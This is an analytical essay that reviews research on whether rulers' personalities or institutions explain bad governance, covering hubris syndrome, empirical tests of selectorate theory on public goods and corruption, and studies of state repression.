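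Regimes may also partly shape their rulers' traits. PsyPost's *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* describes research linking dark traits among ordinary citizens to weaker democracy. Craig Neumann, one of the psychologists involved, thinks that citizens' characters affect their country's democracy and that where people live can also shape their characters. A leader who grew up under a regime that rewarded manipulation might score high on Machiavellianism for that reason. In a study comparing leaders across countries, an effect of the institutions would then look like an effect of his personality.

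### Who wants the job?

Rulers may also differ from other people because of who seeks power. The political scientist Brian Klaas argues in *Corruptible* (2021) that power attracts people who are inclined to abuse it, as well as changing those who hold it, and that bad systems attract more such people than good ones do. In one of two dice studies of honesty that Klaas draws on, Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang had students in Bangalore roll a die in private, report the results and collect more money for higher numbers. The researchers could not detect individual lies, but an implausibly high total indicated cheating. Students who appeared to cheat were more likely to want a government job. Hanna and Wang also found that cheating on the task predicted absenteeism among government nurses, which suggests that the task reflects how people act outside the experiment.

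Sebastian Barfort and colleagues found the opposite in Denmark, where the more honest students preferred public service and the less honest ones preferred better-paid private work. So wanting public office is not a reliable sign of bad character. Someone willing to take bribes can make more money in a corrupt government, but would make less in an honest one than at a bank. Institutions therefore help determine whether public service attracts honest or dishonest people. Reforms may also work slowly, because new rules that attract better applicants don't change the officials already there.

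Few of those students will ever govern, and the evidence on actual politicians is mixed. Nai and Toros cite surveys in which Danish members of parliament scored higher than voters on extraversion and conscientiousness, and Danish politicians scored higher than voters on honesty and humility. But those politicians rated themselves and had an obvious reason to give flattering answers. When experts rated politicians, narcissism ranked highest. Self-selection also doesn't easily explain differences between rulers, because nearly all of them wanted the job. It could do so if some systems filtered ambitious people better than others, for instance through voters who try to pick honest candidates, a possibility that the political scientist James Fearon has modelled.

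### Hubris syndrome

David Owen, a neurologist who was British foreign secretary from 1977 to 1979, thinks that holding office can itself damage a leader's mind. In 2009 he and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed a condition called "hubris syndrome", an acquired change of personality that appears after someone has held substantial power for some time. In an interview with The Psychologist, Owen applied the term only to people who have no mental illness and whose personalities previously seemed normal. He told doctors in *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010) that the syndrome tends to fade once the person no longer holds power.

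Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, sets out the criteria. Owen and Davidson list 14 symptoms, of which nine overlap with recognised personality disorders. The five that they consider unique to the syndrome are:

- identifying oneself with the nation or organisation, so that its interests and one's own seem identical
- speaking of oneself in the third person or as "we"
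- an unshakable belief that one will be vindicated
- restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness
- such confidence in the moral rightness of a plan that its cost and practicality no longer seem to matter

A diagnosis requires at least three of the 14 symptoms, including one of these five. Owen and Davidson applied the criteria to the roughly three dozen American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years. They diagnosed David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush.

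Three symptoms out of 14 is a low bar for national leaders, and hindsight could easily lower it further. Moral certainty about a war looks more like a symptom once the war has gone badly. Owen also recalls in The Conversation's *Hubris, power and the correct way to topple dictators* that he dealt with Blair in person before the invasion of Iraq, so his assessment was not blind. Selten, who wants psychiatrists to recognise the syndrome, concedes that affected leaders are very unlikely to cooperate with researchers. Clinicians therefore can't check the diagnosis in the usual way, by having several of them watch the same interview and compare their conclusions.

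Selten regards narcissistic personality disorder as the hardest alternative to rule out. He argues that most affected leaders probably functioned well before they had power, because exaggerated pride and contempt for others make it difficult to win elections. That premise is doubtful because the strongmen Nai and Toros studied won office despite very high scores for narcissism and psychopathy. Selten knows of no systematic study of what happens to these leaders after they leave power, but he mentions anecdotes suggesting that their lack of self-criticism often persists. That conflicts with Owen's view that the syndrome fades. The disagreement matters because, if a leader's behaviour improved as soon as power ended, it might have been a response to incentives all along.

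Counting words avoids some of these problems, because knowing how a war turned out doesn't affect the count. Peter Garrard, Owen and colleagues found that Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" in periods when they showed other signs of hubris. In *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022) looked for the same shift in 454 mostly unscripted parliamentary replies by four Hungarian prime ministers. Plurals rose from 23 percent of Ferenc Gyurcsány's first-person pronouns in his first term to 54 percent in his second. Orbán's rose from 42 to 57 percent, and then stood at 54 percent in his third term.

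These figures follow the same person over time, which makes them more informative than a single diagnosis. But only two of the four leaders had a second term, and Gyurcsány's first-term figure comes from 26 pronouns. A second-term prime minister may say "we" because the government now has a record to defend. Orbán also returned to office with a two-thirds majority, so the constraints on him loosened at the same time as his speech changed. Gyurcsány's pronouns shifted further than Orbán's, but only Orbán used his second term to rewrite the constitution, so it is hard to see what the pronouns predict about how a leader will behave.

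Psychologists have used laboratory experiments that assign power at random to argue that power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. *Power and Autistic Traits*, a 2016 review, treats these experiments as a hint that power changes real leaders too, while allowing that it may mainly strengthen tendencies they already had. In one well-known experiment, Adam Galinsky and colleagues (2006) asked students to recall an occasion when they had power over someone and then to draw an E on their own foreheads. These students were more likely than others to draw it so that it read correctly from their own side. Charles Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment at about 20 sites for *Many Labs 3* and found no such effect. Eva Ranehill and colleagues (2015) likewise found that "power poses" made people feel more powerful without making them take more risks.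 These brief manipulations have therefore replicated poorly, but even reliable results would reveal little about rulers, because a student who spends an hour in a powerful role has no rivals to fear, no courtiers who depend on favours and no time to form habits. For the same reason, the failed replications are only weak evidence against the idea that ten years of rule change people.

### Rulers who did not want the same things

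The best argument against a purely institutional view is that some rulers pursued ruinous wars that their supporters did not want. Byman and Pollack recount that Hitler's generals opposed the attack on France in 1940 and then the attack on Russia while Britain was still fighting. The Austrian ambassador in Paris wrote in 1808 that only Napoleon still wanted war and that even his army did not. Iran had recovered its lost territory by 1982, but Ayatollah Khomeini continued the war against Iraq for six more years as leading members of the elite turned against it. A ruler who wanted office first and spare revenue second should have stopped much earlier than these men did, and Hitler and Napoleon lost power because they kept fighting.

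Institutionalists can rightly reply that weak institutions explain why nobody stopped these men, but this important point doesn't explain why the men wanted to go on. They can also argue that such gambles sometimes succeed, and that people remember the failures. This argument is more plausible for Napoleon in 1805 than for Hitler in 1941, when even his most obedient generals advised against the attack.

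Other rulers have declined to take money that they could have taken. Julius Nyerere led Tanzania as a one-party state for two decades, lived modestly and gave up the presidency voluntarily in 1985. In the 1970s his government also forced millions of rural people into planned villages, which seriously harmed farming. Greed explains neither his modesty nor the villages. A selectorate theorist could suggest that Nyerere's austerity kept supporters loyal without spending much on them, but that would require evidence that they valued it more than money. The theorist could instead say that Nyerere also wanted to advance African socialism because he believed in it. That seems the more natural explanation, but it gives up the assumption that all rulers want the same things.

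## Does coalition size predict public goods and corruption across countries?

Napoleon and Nyerere could be exceptions to selectorate theory without refuting it, because the theory is mainly about what rulers do on average. Political scientists have therefore tested it on thousands of "country-years", each covering one country in one year. Countries that score high on measures of coalition size tend to have healthier citizens and less corruption, but it is much less clear that coalition size is the reason. Nobody can count a ruler's essential supporters directly, so most researchers have estimated the number from a country's institutions, and their measures look a lot like measures of democracy.

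### How the original test measured W and S

Bueno de Mesquita, Smith, Siverson and Morrow tested the theory most widely in their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They estimated W from four yes-or-no items, which Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016) set out in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*. A country earns a point for each of these:

- the regime is not military
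- the chief executive did not inherit the office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election
- the office is largely open to people outside a ruling family
- political parties compete for power in an established system

The last three items come from Polity. W is the total divided by four, so it has five possible values from 0 to 1. S depends on a single item about how the country selects its legislature and has three possible values.

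None of these items measures how many people are in the winning coalition. A civilian one-party state whose leaders rise through the party would earn the first and third points and get a W of 0.5, even if only a dozen men choose the leader. Bormann and colleagues found that W was larger than S in 1,513 of 12,459 country-years, which is impossible by definition.

Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, report that coalition size (W) has a correlation of 0.8 with democracy and 0.99 with W/S, the ratio of coalition size to selectorate size. The second correlation is so high that the data cannot separate the effect of coalition size from the effect of the loyalty norm, which depends on W/S.

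Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors called their measures "crude and primitive" but thought them good enough to detect broad tendencies. They estimated that moving from the smallest to the largest coalition added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy and cut adult illiteracy by 20 to 40 percent. They also reported that coalition size still mattered after they controlled for democracy, the claim that Clarke and Stone attacked.

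### How the regressions left democracy out

Suppose that an outcome y, such as a country's savings, depends on coalition size W and on democracy D:

y = a + bW + cD + error

The number b is the effect of W when democracy stays the same. W and D usually rise together, so an ordinary regression estimates b from the cases where they diverge. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues did something else, called residualization. They first used W to predict D:

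D = g + hW + r

Here r, the residual, is the part of a country's democracy score that W does not predict. (They used S as a predictor too, which does not affect the argument.) They then put r into the main regression in place of D. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = (a + cg) + (b + ch)W + cr + error

The coefficient on W is now b + ch instead of b, so any effect W shares with democracy is attributed entirely to W. A regression that omits democracy altogether also gives b + ch, because r is uncorrelated with W and dropping it doesn't change W's coefficient. Clarke and Stone showed this with data on government spending, where the coefficient on W was 7.76 both with and without the democracy residuals.

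In the book's regression for savings, the coefficient on W was 12.64. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues had residualized both democracy and income (the logarithm of GDP), so the coefficient contained two biases. For democracy, h was 1.01 and c was −7.74, which gives a bias of −7.82. For income, h was 3.69 and c was 6.24, which gives a bias of 23.04 when calculated from the unrounded values. Subtracting the total bias of 15.22 from 12.64 leaves −2.58, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

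Income accounts for the entire reversal. Correcting for democracy alone would have raised the coefficient to 20.46, because more democratic countries saved less when the other factors were held fixed. The dispute was mostly about democracy, but the savings result failed because countries with high W scores also tended to be rich.

For government spending as a share of GDP, the coefficient on W changed from 2.32, which appeared to support the theory, to −4.47, which appeared to contradict it. Both were statistically significant. But neither result is clear evidence about the theory, which expects rulers with small coalitions to tax more heavily but spend a smaller share of their revenue. Their spending could therefore be a larger or a smaller share of GDP.

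### What survived the correction

Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 coefficients from the book's two central empirical chapters. Of these, 28 lost statistical significance and five became significant in the opposite direction. Residualization had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 cases. The original estimate for life expectancy was more than four times too large, and the corrected estimate implies a gap of less than three and a half years between the smallest and largest coalitions. The coefficients for corruption and health spending shrank by at least 75 percent and were no longer significant. A few results, including those for trade and the number of doctors, became stronger.

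Clarke and Stone also tried a different measure of W/S, taken from the political scientist Bingham Powell. With it, two results supported the theory, ten contradicted it and 17 were inconclusive.

Their statistical point is correct, but it isn't clear that b is the right quantity to estimate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues told Clarke and Stone that they regarded democracy as partly a product of W. If so, b + ch measures the total effect of coalition size, including its effect through democracy. The same could be true of income, since large coalitions make countries richer according to the theory.

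Anyone who adopts this defence must give up the claim that W matters even after controlling for democracy, which was the book's most distinctive finding. The defence also assumes that causation runs only from coalition size to income and democracy. If countries become more democratic as they grow richer, then b + ch includes effects of wealth that W did not cause. W's effect on life expectancy could plausibly lie anywhere between the two estimates, or below both if something unmeasured, such as colonial history, affected both institutions and hospitals.

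### The reply

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues responded in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of residualization and ran new tests that instead controlled for the elements of democracy that are not part of W. Coalition size had the predicted effect, at a statistically significant level, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

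The two sides reached such different totals partly because they controlled for different things. Clarke and Stone controlled for a whole democracy score, which overlaps with the items that make up W, so their test may have been too strict. Morrow and colleagues first removed those items from the democracy score, which in Polity's case leaves mainly the constraints on the executive. Their result is decent evidence that competitive elections and parties predict good government better than the rest of democracy does. It is weaker evidence that the number of supporters matters, because competitive elections might also improve government by keeping bad candidates out.

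The 31 outcomes are not independent tests, because they involve many of the same countries and the same measure of W. One omitted factor could therefore produce most of the successes. Some of the book's own tests were also close to circular. Its "core" public goods include political rights and civil liberties, but countries where many people take part in choosing the ruler already have such rights, as Hanson and Gallagher point out in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (2012).

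### Newer tests with V-Dem's data

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced the old index with one built from V-Dem's indicators. They compared it with eight common measures of regime type as a predictor of 30 government policies, using two criteria. The Akaike information criterion measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for extra parameters, and Vuong's test assesses whether one of two models fits reliably better than the other. The new measure generally performed better, both across all countries and among democracies and non-democracies separately.

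The result among non-democracies is the most interesting, because a measure that only separated democracies from dictatorships could not predict differences among them. Still, the new measure may fit better than its rivals because it makes finer distinctions, or because its components happen to track good administration. The better fit shows that the measure is useful for prediction, but not that enlarging a ruler's coalition would improve schools or that its indicators reflect how many supporters a ruler needs.

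The most recent large test, by Melnick and colleagues, uses the same measure for 165 countries between 1970 and 2019. Its regressions include country fixed effects, so they compare each country with itself at other times. This removes the influence of anything that stays constant within a country, such as colonial history, and is the main improvement on the 2003 tests. The regressions also control for income, growth, population and natural resources.

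When W rises from 0.4 to 0.8, roughly from the 25th to the 70th percentile, the public-goods score rises by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is two-fifths of a standard deviation, and about four times the change associated with a leader's first ten years in office. Private goods' share of the total falls by 0.04, or a quarter of a standard deviation. These effects are moderate, and much less dramatic than a 13.5-year difference in life expectancy.

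The public-goods score is V-Dem experts' judgment of whether people have equal access to public services regardless of their politics, and Melnick and colleagues admit that a government could do well on it by giving everyone very little. The private-goods score is the experts' rating of corruption in the public sector. Because neither score measures spending, they cannot show whether public goods take up a larger share of the budget as W grows, which is where the square-root and logarithmic versions of the model differ. V-Dem's experts also supply the ratings behind W, and an expert who dislikes a government may mark it down on everything.

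Melnick and colleagues got similar results when they used Polity's score in place of W. This makes the link between institutions and governance more credible, but it also means their data do not show that coalition size explains governance better than democracy does.

### Corruption under parties, soldiers and presidents

One way to separate the effect of coalition size from that of fair elections is to compare rulers whose coalitions differ in size but whose elections are equally fair. Teorell and Lindberg (2019), in *Beyond Democracy-Dictatorship Measures*, attempted a similar comparison for 192 countries from 1789 to 2016. They scored each executive on five bases of power: inheritance, military force, a ruling party, direct election and the confidence of a legislature. They also controlled for how many people could vote and how fair the elections were.

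Selectorate theorists treat single-party regimes as the extreme case of a small winning coalition and a large selectorate, so these regimes should be the most corrupt. Teorell and Lindberg found instead that executives who relied on a ruling party were significantly less corrupt, while those who relied on the military were more corrupt. Monarchs did not resemble the military-backed executives, although their coalitions are supposedly about as small. Among elected leaders, the theory predicts more corruption under prime ministers than under presidents, since a minority government can survive with less than half the vote. But direct election was associated with more corruption, and dependence on a legislature made no clear difference.

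These results count against the theory, though perhaps less heavily than Teorell and Lindberg suggest. The right to vote and the fairness of elections help determine W, so holding them fixed removes much of the variation that the theory is about. Teorell and Lindberg also describe the tests as exploratory.

They argue that military rulers are corrupt because coups tend to lead to more coups, so a general in power expects to lose it soon and takes what he can. This explanation assumes nothing about the characters of generals. Another institutional explanation can therefore succeed where selectorate theory fails. In this case, how long the ruler expects to stay in power seems to matter more than the number of supporters.

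### Who counts as a supporter in an autocracy?

All these tests assume that one can tell from a country's institutions roughly how many supporters its ruler needs. Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt this for autocracies. They argue that the selectorate and the winning coalition may not be very useful concepts, let alone measurable ones, where no working rule determines who takes power next. They conclude that the theory is an imprecise tool for understanding authoritarian rule.

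Bormann and colleagues proposed counting ethnic groups instead. They define S as everyone outside the groups that face political discrimination, and W as the population share of the groups with members in the executive. Both measures are continuous, and W can never exceed S. But a president who appoints ministers from his own ethnic group does not need the support of all its members. Taken literally, this measure would put nearly the whole population of an ethnically uniform dictatorship in the winning coalition.

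For *Behind the Throne* (2025), a much larger project, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 country experts directly about the supporters of some 2,000 regimes since 1789. A group counts as a supporter if it backs the regime and losing its backing would substantially raise the chance of collapse. The experts rated the size of these groups on a five-point scale from about 1 percent of the population or less to more than 30 percent, and V-Dem's statistical model converted the ratings into scores between −3.9 and +2.9.

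| Type of regime | Average size score | Regimes far from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 1.4 | |
| Dominant-party autocracy | 0.9 | China in the 2000s (1.7); Afghanistan under Soviet occupation (−1.1) |
| Personalist autocracy | 0.0 | |
| Military regime | −0.3 | Egypt under Nasser (1.3); Bolivia in the 1820s and 1830s (below −2) |
| Autocratic monarchy | −0.3 | |

The averages are in the order most political scientists would expect, but the regime types overlap heavily. More than 10 percent of the scores for military regimes are higher than the typical dominant-party score. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that using institutions to estimate coalition size introduces considerable error. This could plausibly explain some of selectorate theory's weaker results, because random error in a predictor usually makes its effect look smaller than it is. But if the error is related to democracy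 or wealth, it could bias the results in either direction.

Even experts find it hard to identify a regime's essential supporters. All of them agreed that the army was essential in Myanmar in 2002, but they split evenly on whether it was in Saudi Arabia in 1997. A ruler's popularity is also a poor guide to the size of the coalition. In Rwanda in 1980, a separate survey of experts estimated that the bloc supporting President Habyarimana made up 62 percent of the population, yet the support-group score was well below the world median because the regime depended on only a few groups, including party elites and army officers.

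The new scores also measure something slightly different from W. In a democracy, they cover the groups that uphold the electoral system, including many who voted against the government, whereas W covers only the smaller group that keeps a particular leader in office. The two measures are closest in a military junta, where supporting the regime is effectively the same as supporting the rulers.

### Small coalitions and fast growth in East Asia

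Measurement problems matter less when researchers examine a few countries closely. Hanson and Gallagher compare six periods of authoritarian rule in East Asia. Taiwan after 1949, South Korea after 1961, China after 1978 and Vietnam after 1986 all grew quickly while small groups held power. China under Mao and North Korea had ruling groups of about the same size but far worse results, although North Korea's economy kept pace with the South's until the 1970s.

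Hanson and Gallagher argue that these countries differed in who belonged to the coalition and what its members wanted. If coalition size were decisive, the countries should have looked alike. In Taiwan and South Korea, the governments shared influence with private business, and land reform had removed the old landed elite. In North Korea, the coalition consisted of the ruler's family, party officials and the military, who had reason to protect the planned economy. China and Vietnam changed course without any matching change in W or S as the 2003 book measured them.

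These governments also improved public welfare while repressing their opponents. In the theory, schools and political freedoms are parts of one package of public goods, which rulers with small coalitions have little reason to supply. Hanson and Gallagher think such rulers can calm an excluded population with economic benefits while also policing it, and that the mix depends on what the state can deliver.

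The objection is strong against the claim that small coalitions produce poverty, but weaker against the model itself, because the model does not specify how rulers use their spare revenue. We should therefore expect countries with small coalitions to vary widely. Hanson and Gallagher chose their cases partly because those cases fit the theory poorly, so the comparison cannot show how often rulers with small coalitions govern well.

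It also does not settle whether the coalition's members or the rulers themselves made the difference. Hanson and Gallagher reject the idea that a few rulers happened to want development, because elites in all these countries wanted it and faced outside threats that made it urgent. That explains why the elites tried to industrialise, but not why Mao and his successors tried in such different ways.

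In the new support-group data, China's score of 1.7 in the 2000s is higher than the average for democracies. A defender of the theory could therefore reclassify one of the successes by arguing that China's coalition was perhaps not small. But if China's coalition counts as small when researchers look at its institutions and large when they ask experts, almost any outcome there could be made to fit the theory.

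### Leaders who last and regimes that last

Autocrats outlast democrats on average, as selectorate theorists expect, but Teorell and Lindberg found big differences among autocrats. Hereditary rulers lasted by far the longest, while leaders who depended on the military lost office sooner than others. Relying on a ruling party made no significant difference to tenure over the whole period since 1789, though it was associated with longer tenure in the 20th century. Teorell and Lindberg suggest that monarchs last because everyone knows who will succeed them, which has little to do with the size of a monarch's coalition.

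The support-group data seem at first to contradict the theory more directly. *Who Rules?* (2025), a study of regimes since 1789, found that those with larger coalitions survived significantly longer, both among autocracies and across all countries (summarised in Kiflemariam and Knutsen 2026, *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*).

But a regime is a set of rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power, and it can outlast many leaders. Mexico under the PRI changed its president every six years and kept the same regime for most of the 20th century. By contrast, a dictator may rule for 30 years and leave behind a system that collapses within months. Large coalitions could therefore shorten leaders' careers and also make regimes last longer.

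The details fit the theory fairly well. Larger coalitions were associated with fewer breakdowns through popular uprisings, as one would expect if rulers with large coalitions keep the public reasonably content, but not with fewer military coups. Kiflemariam and Knutsen say that narrow coalitions are more vulnerable to coups, but their estimates for size do not support this, so any such effect would have to come from a lack of variety among the supporters. The finding would count more strongly against the theory if it also held for individual leaders in personalist autocracies, where the ruler and the regime are hard to tell apart.

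The variety of a regime's supporters is a bigger problem for selectorate theory than their number. With the number of supporters held constant, the yearly risk of breakdown falls from about 10 percent for a regime backed by one social group to less than 4 percent for a regime backed by ten or more. At those rates, about a third of the single-group regimes would last ten years, compared with two-thirds of those with ten or more groups. Some of this difference may be reverse causation, since groups have good reason to back a regime that already looks secure. But if variety causes even part of it, the theory is missing something, because supporters in its model are almost interchangeable.

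Who a ruler's supporters are seems to affect public goods too. Knutsen and colleagues report from related work that regimes supported by the urban working class expanded welfare programmes more than other regimes did, and also extended them to other social groups. Two rulers who need the same number of supporters may therefore govern quite differently, depending on whether those supporters are factory workers or landowners.

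## Does coalition size predict repression?

Selectorate theorists also expect rulers with small coalitions to be more violent, and their explanation doesn't depend on those rulers being cruel. When few people share the benefits of power, those people have more to protect and everyone else has more to gain from a change of ruler. The most democratic countries repress far less than the rest. But partial democracies repress about as much as dictatorships, and some measures of democracy lower a country's score for repression, so the evidence for the theory is weaker than it first looks.

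### Why a small coalition gives a ruler reasons to repress

According to a passage from *The Logic of Political Survival* that a reader copied onto Douban, a Chinese book site, people in the selectorate but outside the coalition will always support a challenger, because a new ruler might let them in. The ruler can use violence to discourage them. This is most worthwhile when a place in the coalition is very valuable, which is the case when the coalition (W) is small, and especially when the selectorate (S) is small too.

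In the simplified model from earlier, with revenue of $1 million, each supporter receives private payments of about $43,000 in the junta, $25,000 in the autocracy with rigged elections and $284 in the democracy. An outsider's chance of a lasting place under a new ruler is W/S, which is 50 percent in the junta and the democracy but 1 percent in the autocracy. On average, a change of ruler is therefore worth about $21,500 per round to an outsider in the junta, $250 in the autocracy and $140 in the democracy.

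The book therefore predicts more oppression of the selectorate in juntas and monarchies than in rigged-election autocracies and democracies. This is hard to reconcile with Stalin's Soviet Union or Saddam Hussein's Iraq, which held rigged elections with universal suffrage and killed on a scale that few juntas have matched.

Fear of revolt explains such cases better. People with almost no chance of joining the coalition may still want to overthrow the system, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect rulers with oil or aid money to respond by restricting freedom of assembly and information. Coalition members have reason to go along with these restrictions because they would lose their privileges if outsiders gained a say. This explanation doesn't assume that the ruler or the supporters enjoy violence.

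### Little gain until democracy is nearly complete

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2005), Bueno de Mesquita, Downs and colleagues examined which parts of democracy reduce repression. They used Polity's five components rather than W, and tested how well each predicted a country's score on the Political Terror Scale five years later, using data from 1976 to 2001. The delay makes it less likely that repression caused the institutions, and a three-year delay gave the same results. They controlled for the country's current terror score, its population and whether it was at war.

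For four components they also added an indicator of whether the country had reached the highest possible score, so that the regression could detect a jump at the top. (The fifth, regulation of participation, reaches its maximum exactly when party competition does.)

A country's overall democracy score did not reliably predict its later repression (coefficient −0.57, standard error 0.50), and neither did reaching +6, the usual cut-off for a democracy (−0.49, standard error 0.46). Negative coefficients mean less repression. The indicators for top scores predicted repression much better. The table shows their results from the regression that adjusts for income, with 900 country-years.

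| Top score reached on | Coefficient | Standard error | Odds of a worse terror score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiparty competition | −3.93 | 1.25 | Divided by about 51 |
| Limits on the executive | −1.84 | 0.68 | Divided by about 6 |
| Open recruitment of the executive | −1.40 | 0.90 | Divided by about 4 (not significant) |
| Competitive election of the executive | +2.20 | 1.04 | Multiplied by about 9 |

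Together the four indicators are associated with a large and significant fall in repression, while progress below the top scores has no clear effect. The positive coefficient for elections comes from a small group of countries, mostly in Latin America, though Thailand and Ghana were at times among them. These countries held competitive elections but restricted parties or left the executive fairly unconstrained, and they were more repressive than otherwise similar countries.

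The simple averages show the same jump. Across Polity's six levels of party competition, from none to full multiparty competition, the average terror score is 3.15, 2.98, 3.00, 3.11, 2.76 and 1.58. Countries with full limits on the executive but incomplete party competition average 2.77, while those that also have full competition average 1.51. When a country with full competition dropped one level over five years, its terror score rose sharply.

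I trust the jump more than the exact ranking of its causes. The estimate for multiparty competition is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval that runs from about a 4-fold to a nearly 600-fold reduction in the odds. Without the income adjustment, in a larger sample of 1,384 country-years, the coefficient is half as large and just misses significance. The adjustment is also weak because it uses residualized income, as the 2003 book did, so any benefit of wealth that full democracies share still counts as a benefit of democracy.

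Cause and effect are also hard to separate, and a five-year delay only partly solves this problem. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that coalitions shrink when the risk of a coup rises. A ruler who fears a coup also has reason to arrest and kill people, so the threat could cause both the small coalition and the repression.

### Does a threshold fit the theory?

In the theory, coalition size has a gradual effect. With the square-root utilities used earlier, public goods take up 9 percent of a ruler's spending when W is 10, half when W is 100 and 83 percent when W is 500. If safety from state violence behaved like other public goods, most of the improvement should come early, as a tiny coalition grows to a modest size, but the 2005 study found nearly the opposite.

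A defender could appeal to the model of revolt, in which rulers with middling coalitions face the most danger. The sociologist Helen Fein proposed a similar idea in 1995, which she called "More Murder in the Middle." She argued that as a dictatorship opens up, challengers appear and the elite responds with more violence than it needed before. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found this curve for the overall Polity score, with repression starting to fall only at about −2 on the scale from −10 to +10. When they separated the score's components, however, they found the same curve for openness of recruitment but the reverse for competition for the executive.

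Perhaps Polity's steps track W badly. A president who can ban parties or rig the count may depend on the same few generals whether his country is at the second level of competition or the fourth. W would then jump when he could actually lose an election. This seems plausible to me, but it would also mean that the original index of W, which gives partial credit for partial reforms, is of little use for the countries in the middle.

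The study's own explanation has less to do with coalition size. Where parties really compete, a ruler gains little by crushing a rival who may soon take power and retaliate. In Teorell and Lindberg's account, expecting to lose power leads generals to steal, but in this explanation the same expectation improves a ruler's conduct. The difference may lie in what a general and a prime minister can each expect to happen after losing power.

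### How much of the result is true by definition?

Hill (2013) argues in *The Concept of Personal Integrity Rights in Empirical Research* that part of the link between democracy and repression is circular. Polity's coders give their lowest rating for party competition, "repressed", only to regimes that have shown they can suppress their opponents. Their manual also lists the killing, jailing and exile of opposition leaders as possible grounds for one of the three lowest ratings. The Political Terror Scale also counts political imprisonment, so a government that jails its opponents can score worse on both scales for the same act.

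To illustrate the problem, Hill used David Cingranelli and David Richards's dataset, which scores four kinds of abuse separately. He related each kind to several measures of democracy across 3,240 country-years, controlling for income and population. Higher numbers mean that democracy is associated with less of that abuse.

| Measure of democracy | Political imprisonment | Torture | Disappearance | Killing |
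|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polity, party competition | 2.78 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Polity, limits on the executive | 2.24 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Competitive elections (separate dataset) | 1.11 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The coefficient for party competition is more than seven times as large for imprisonment as for killing, and no coefficient for killing is statistically significant. Hill calls these regressions illustrations, and they are much simpler than the models in the 2005 study. Even so, they make it hard to treat "democracy reduces repression" as a single finding.

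The five-year delay in the 2005 study reduces double counting, since an arrest that lowered a country's competition score in 1985 could not also raise its terror score in 1990. But regimes change slowly, and a government that jailed opponents in 1985 was probably still jailing them five years later.

A selectorate theorist could also say that the table is close to what the theory predicts. Rulers who repress to keep office should target political rivals, and prison is an obvious way to remove them. Hill points out that much torture and killing does not target dissidents. The numbers are therefore consistent with both the circularity and the theory, and telling the two explanations apart would require data on who the victims were.

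Christopher Fariss (2014) argues in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* that monitors have become stricter, so an unchanged score can hide a real improvement. The equations in the 2005 study do not adjust for the year. Many countries became partly democratic in the 1980s and 1990s, and if monitors judged them more harshly than they had judged earlier governments, the study could understate the benefit of partial democracy. Stricter standards would not explain why full democracies score so much better than partial ones in the same year.

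### Courts and civil wars as predictors

A statistically significant coefficient can still be useless for prediction. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Explanations for State Repression*, Hill and Jones (2014) therefore tested how well different factors predict repression in data not used to fit the model. They started with a model that used only income and population, then checked whether adding each factor made the predictions more accurate. They also used random forests, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and measured how much accuracy fell when they shuffled the values of each factor.

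Few factors helped much in predicting repression. Civil war and democracy were among the strongest predictors, but Hill and Jones discount both. Researchers classify a conflict as a civil war partly by its death toll, which probably includes many civilians whom the government killed, so civil war overlaps with repression much as democracy does.

They were more interested in judicial independence, constitutional guarantees of a fair trial, common-law legal systems, revenue from natural resources and a large share of young people in the population, all of which predicted abuse well. The result for resource revenue fits selectorate theory's account of rulers with oil money. The results for courts are more ambiguous. The theory treats the rule of law as a public good that rulers with large coalitions supply, but an independent judge could also restrain a ruler who needs only a handful of supporters.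 Having courts is clearly not enough to restrain a ruler, as *Strategies of Repression* describes how autocrats put challengers on trial to persuade other insiders that the ruler is still in charge.

In *Predicting Government Violence to Improve Theory and Practice*, a summary for general readers, Hill and Jones report a second analysis with factors they had left out of the first. Economic sanctions predicted abuse especially well, and they conclude that policymakers could change sanctions more easily than most other causes. I am doubtful about this conclusion because foreign governments often impose sanctions in response to abuse, so sanctions could predict abuse very well without causing any. The same caution applies to courts, since a ruler who plans to torture people may first dismiss the judges.

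### Whom do democracies protect?

Democracies also torture. Monroe (2013), in *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights*, reports that elections, free speech and independent courts reduce abuses on average but do nothing to limit torture once a government faces violent opposition. Torture is also hard to stop. Between 1981 and 1999, more than 90 percent of countries that reportedly used it in one year used it again the next. Presidents cannot watch every police officer and soldier, and a separation of powers can make an existing practice harder to end. Barack Obama, for example, promised to close the Guantánamo Bay camps but needed Congress to cooperate.

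Effective courts can also lead torturers to switch from beatings, which leave scars that a victim can show a judge, to methods such as waterboarding, which leave no visible marks and are easier to deny. Some of the apparent advantage of countries with good courts may therefore come from better concealment. But free journalists and lawyers uncover abuses that would stay secret in a dictatorship, so it is unclear which way the scores are biased overall.

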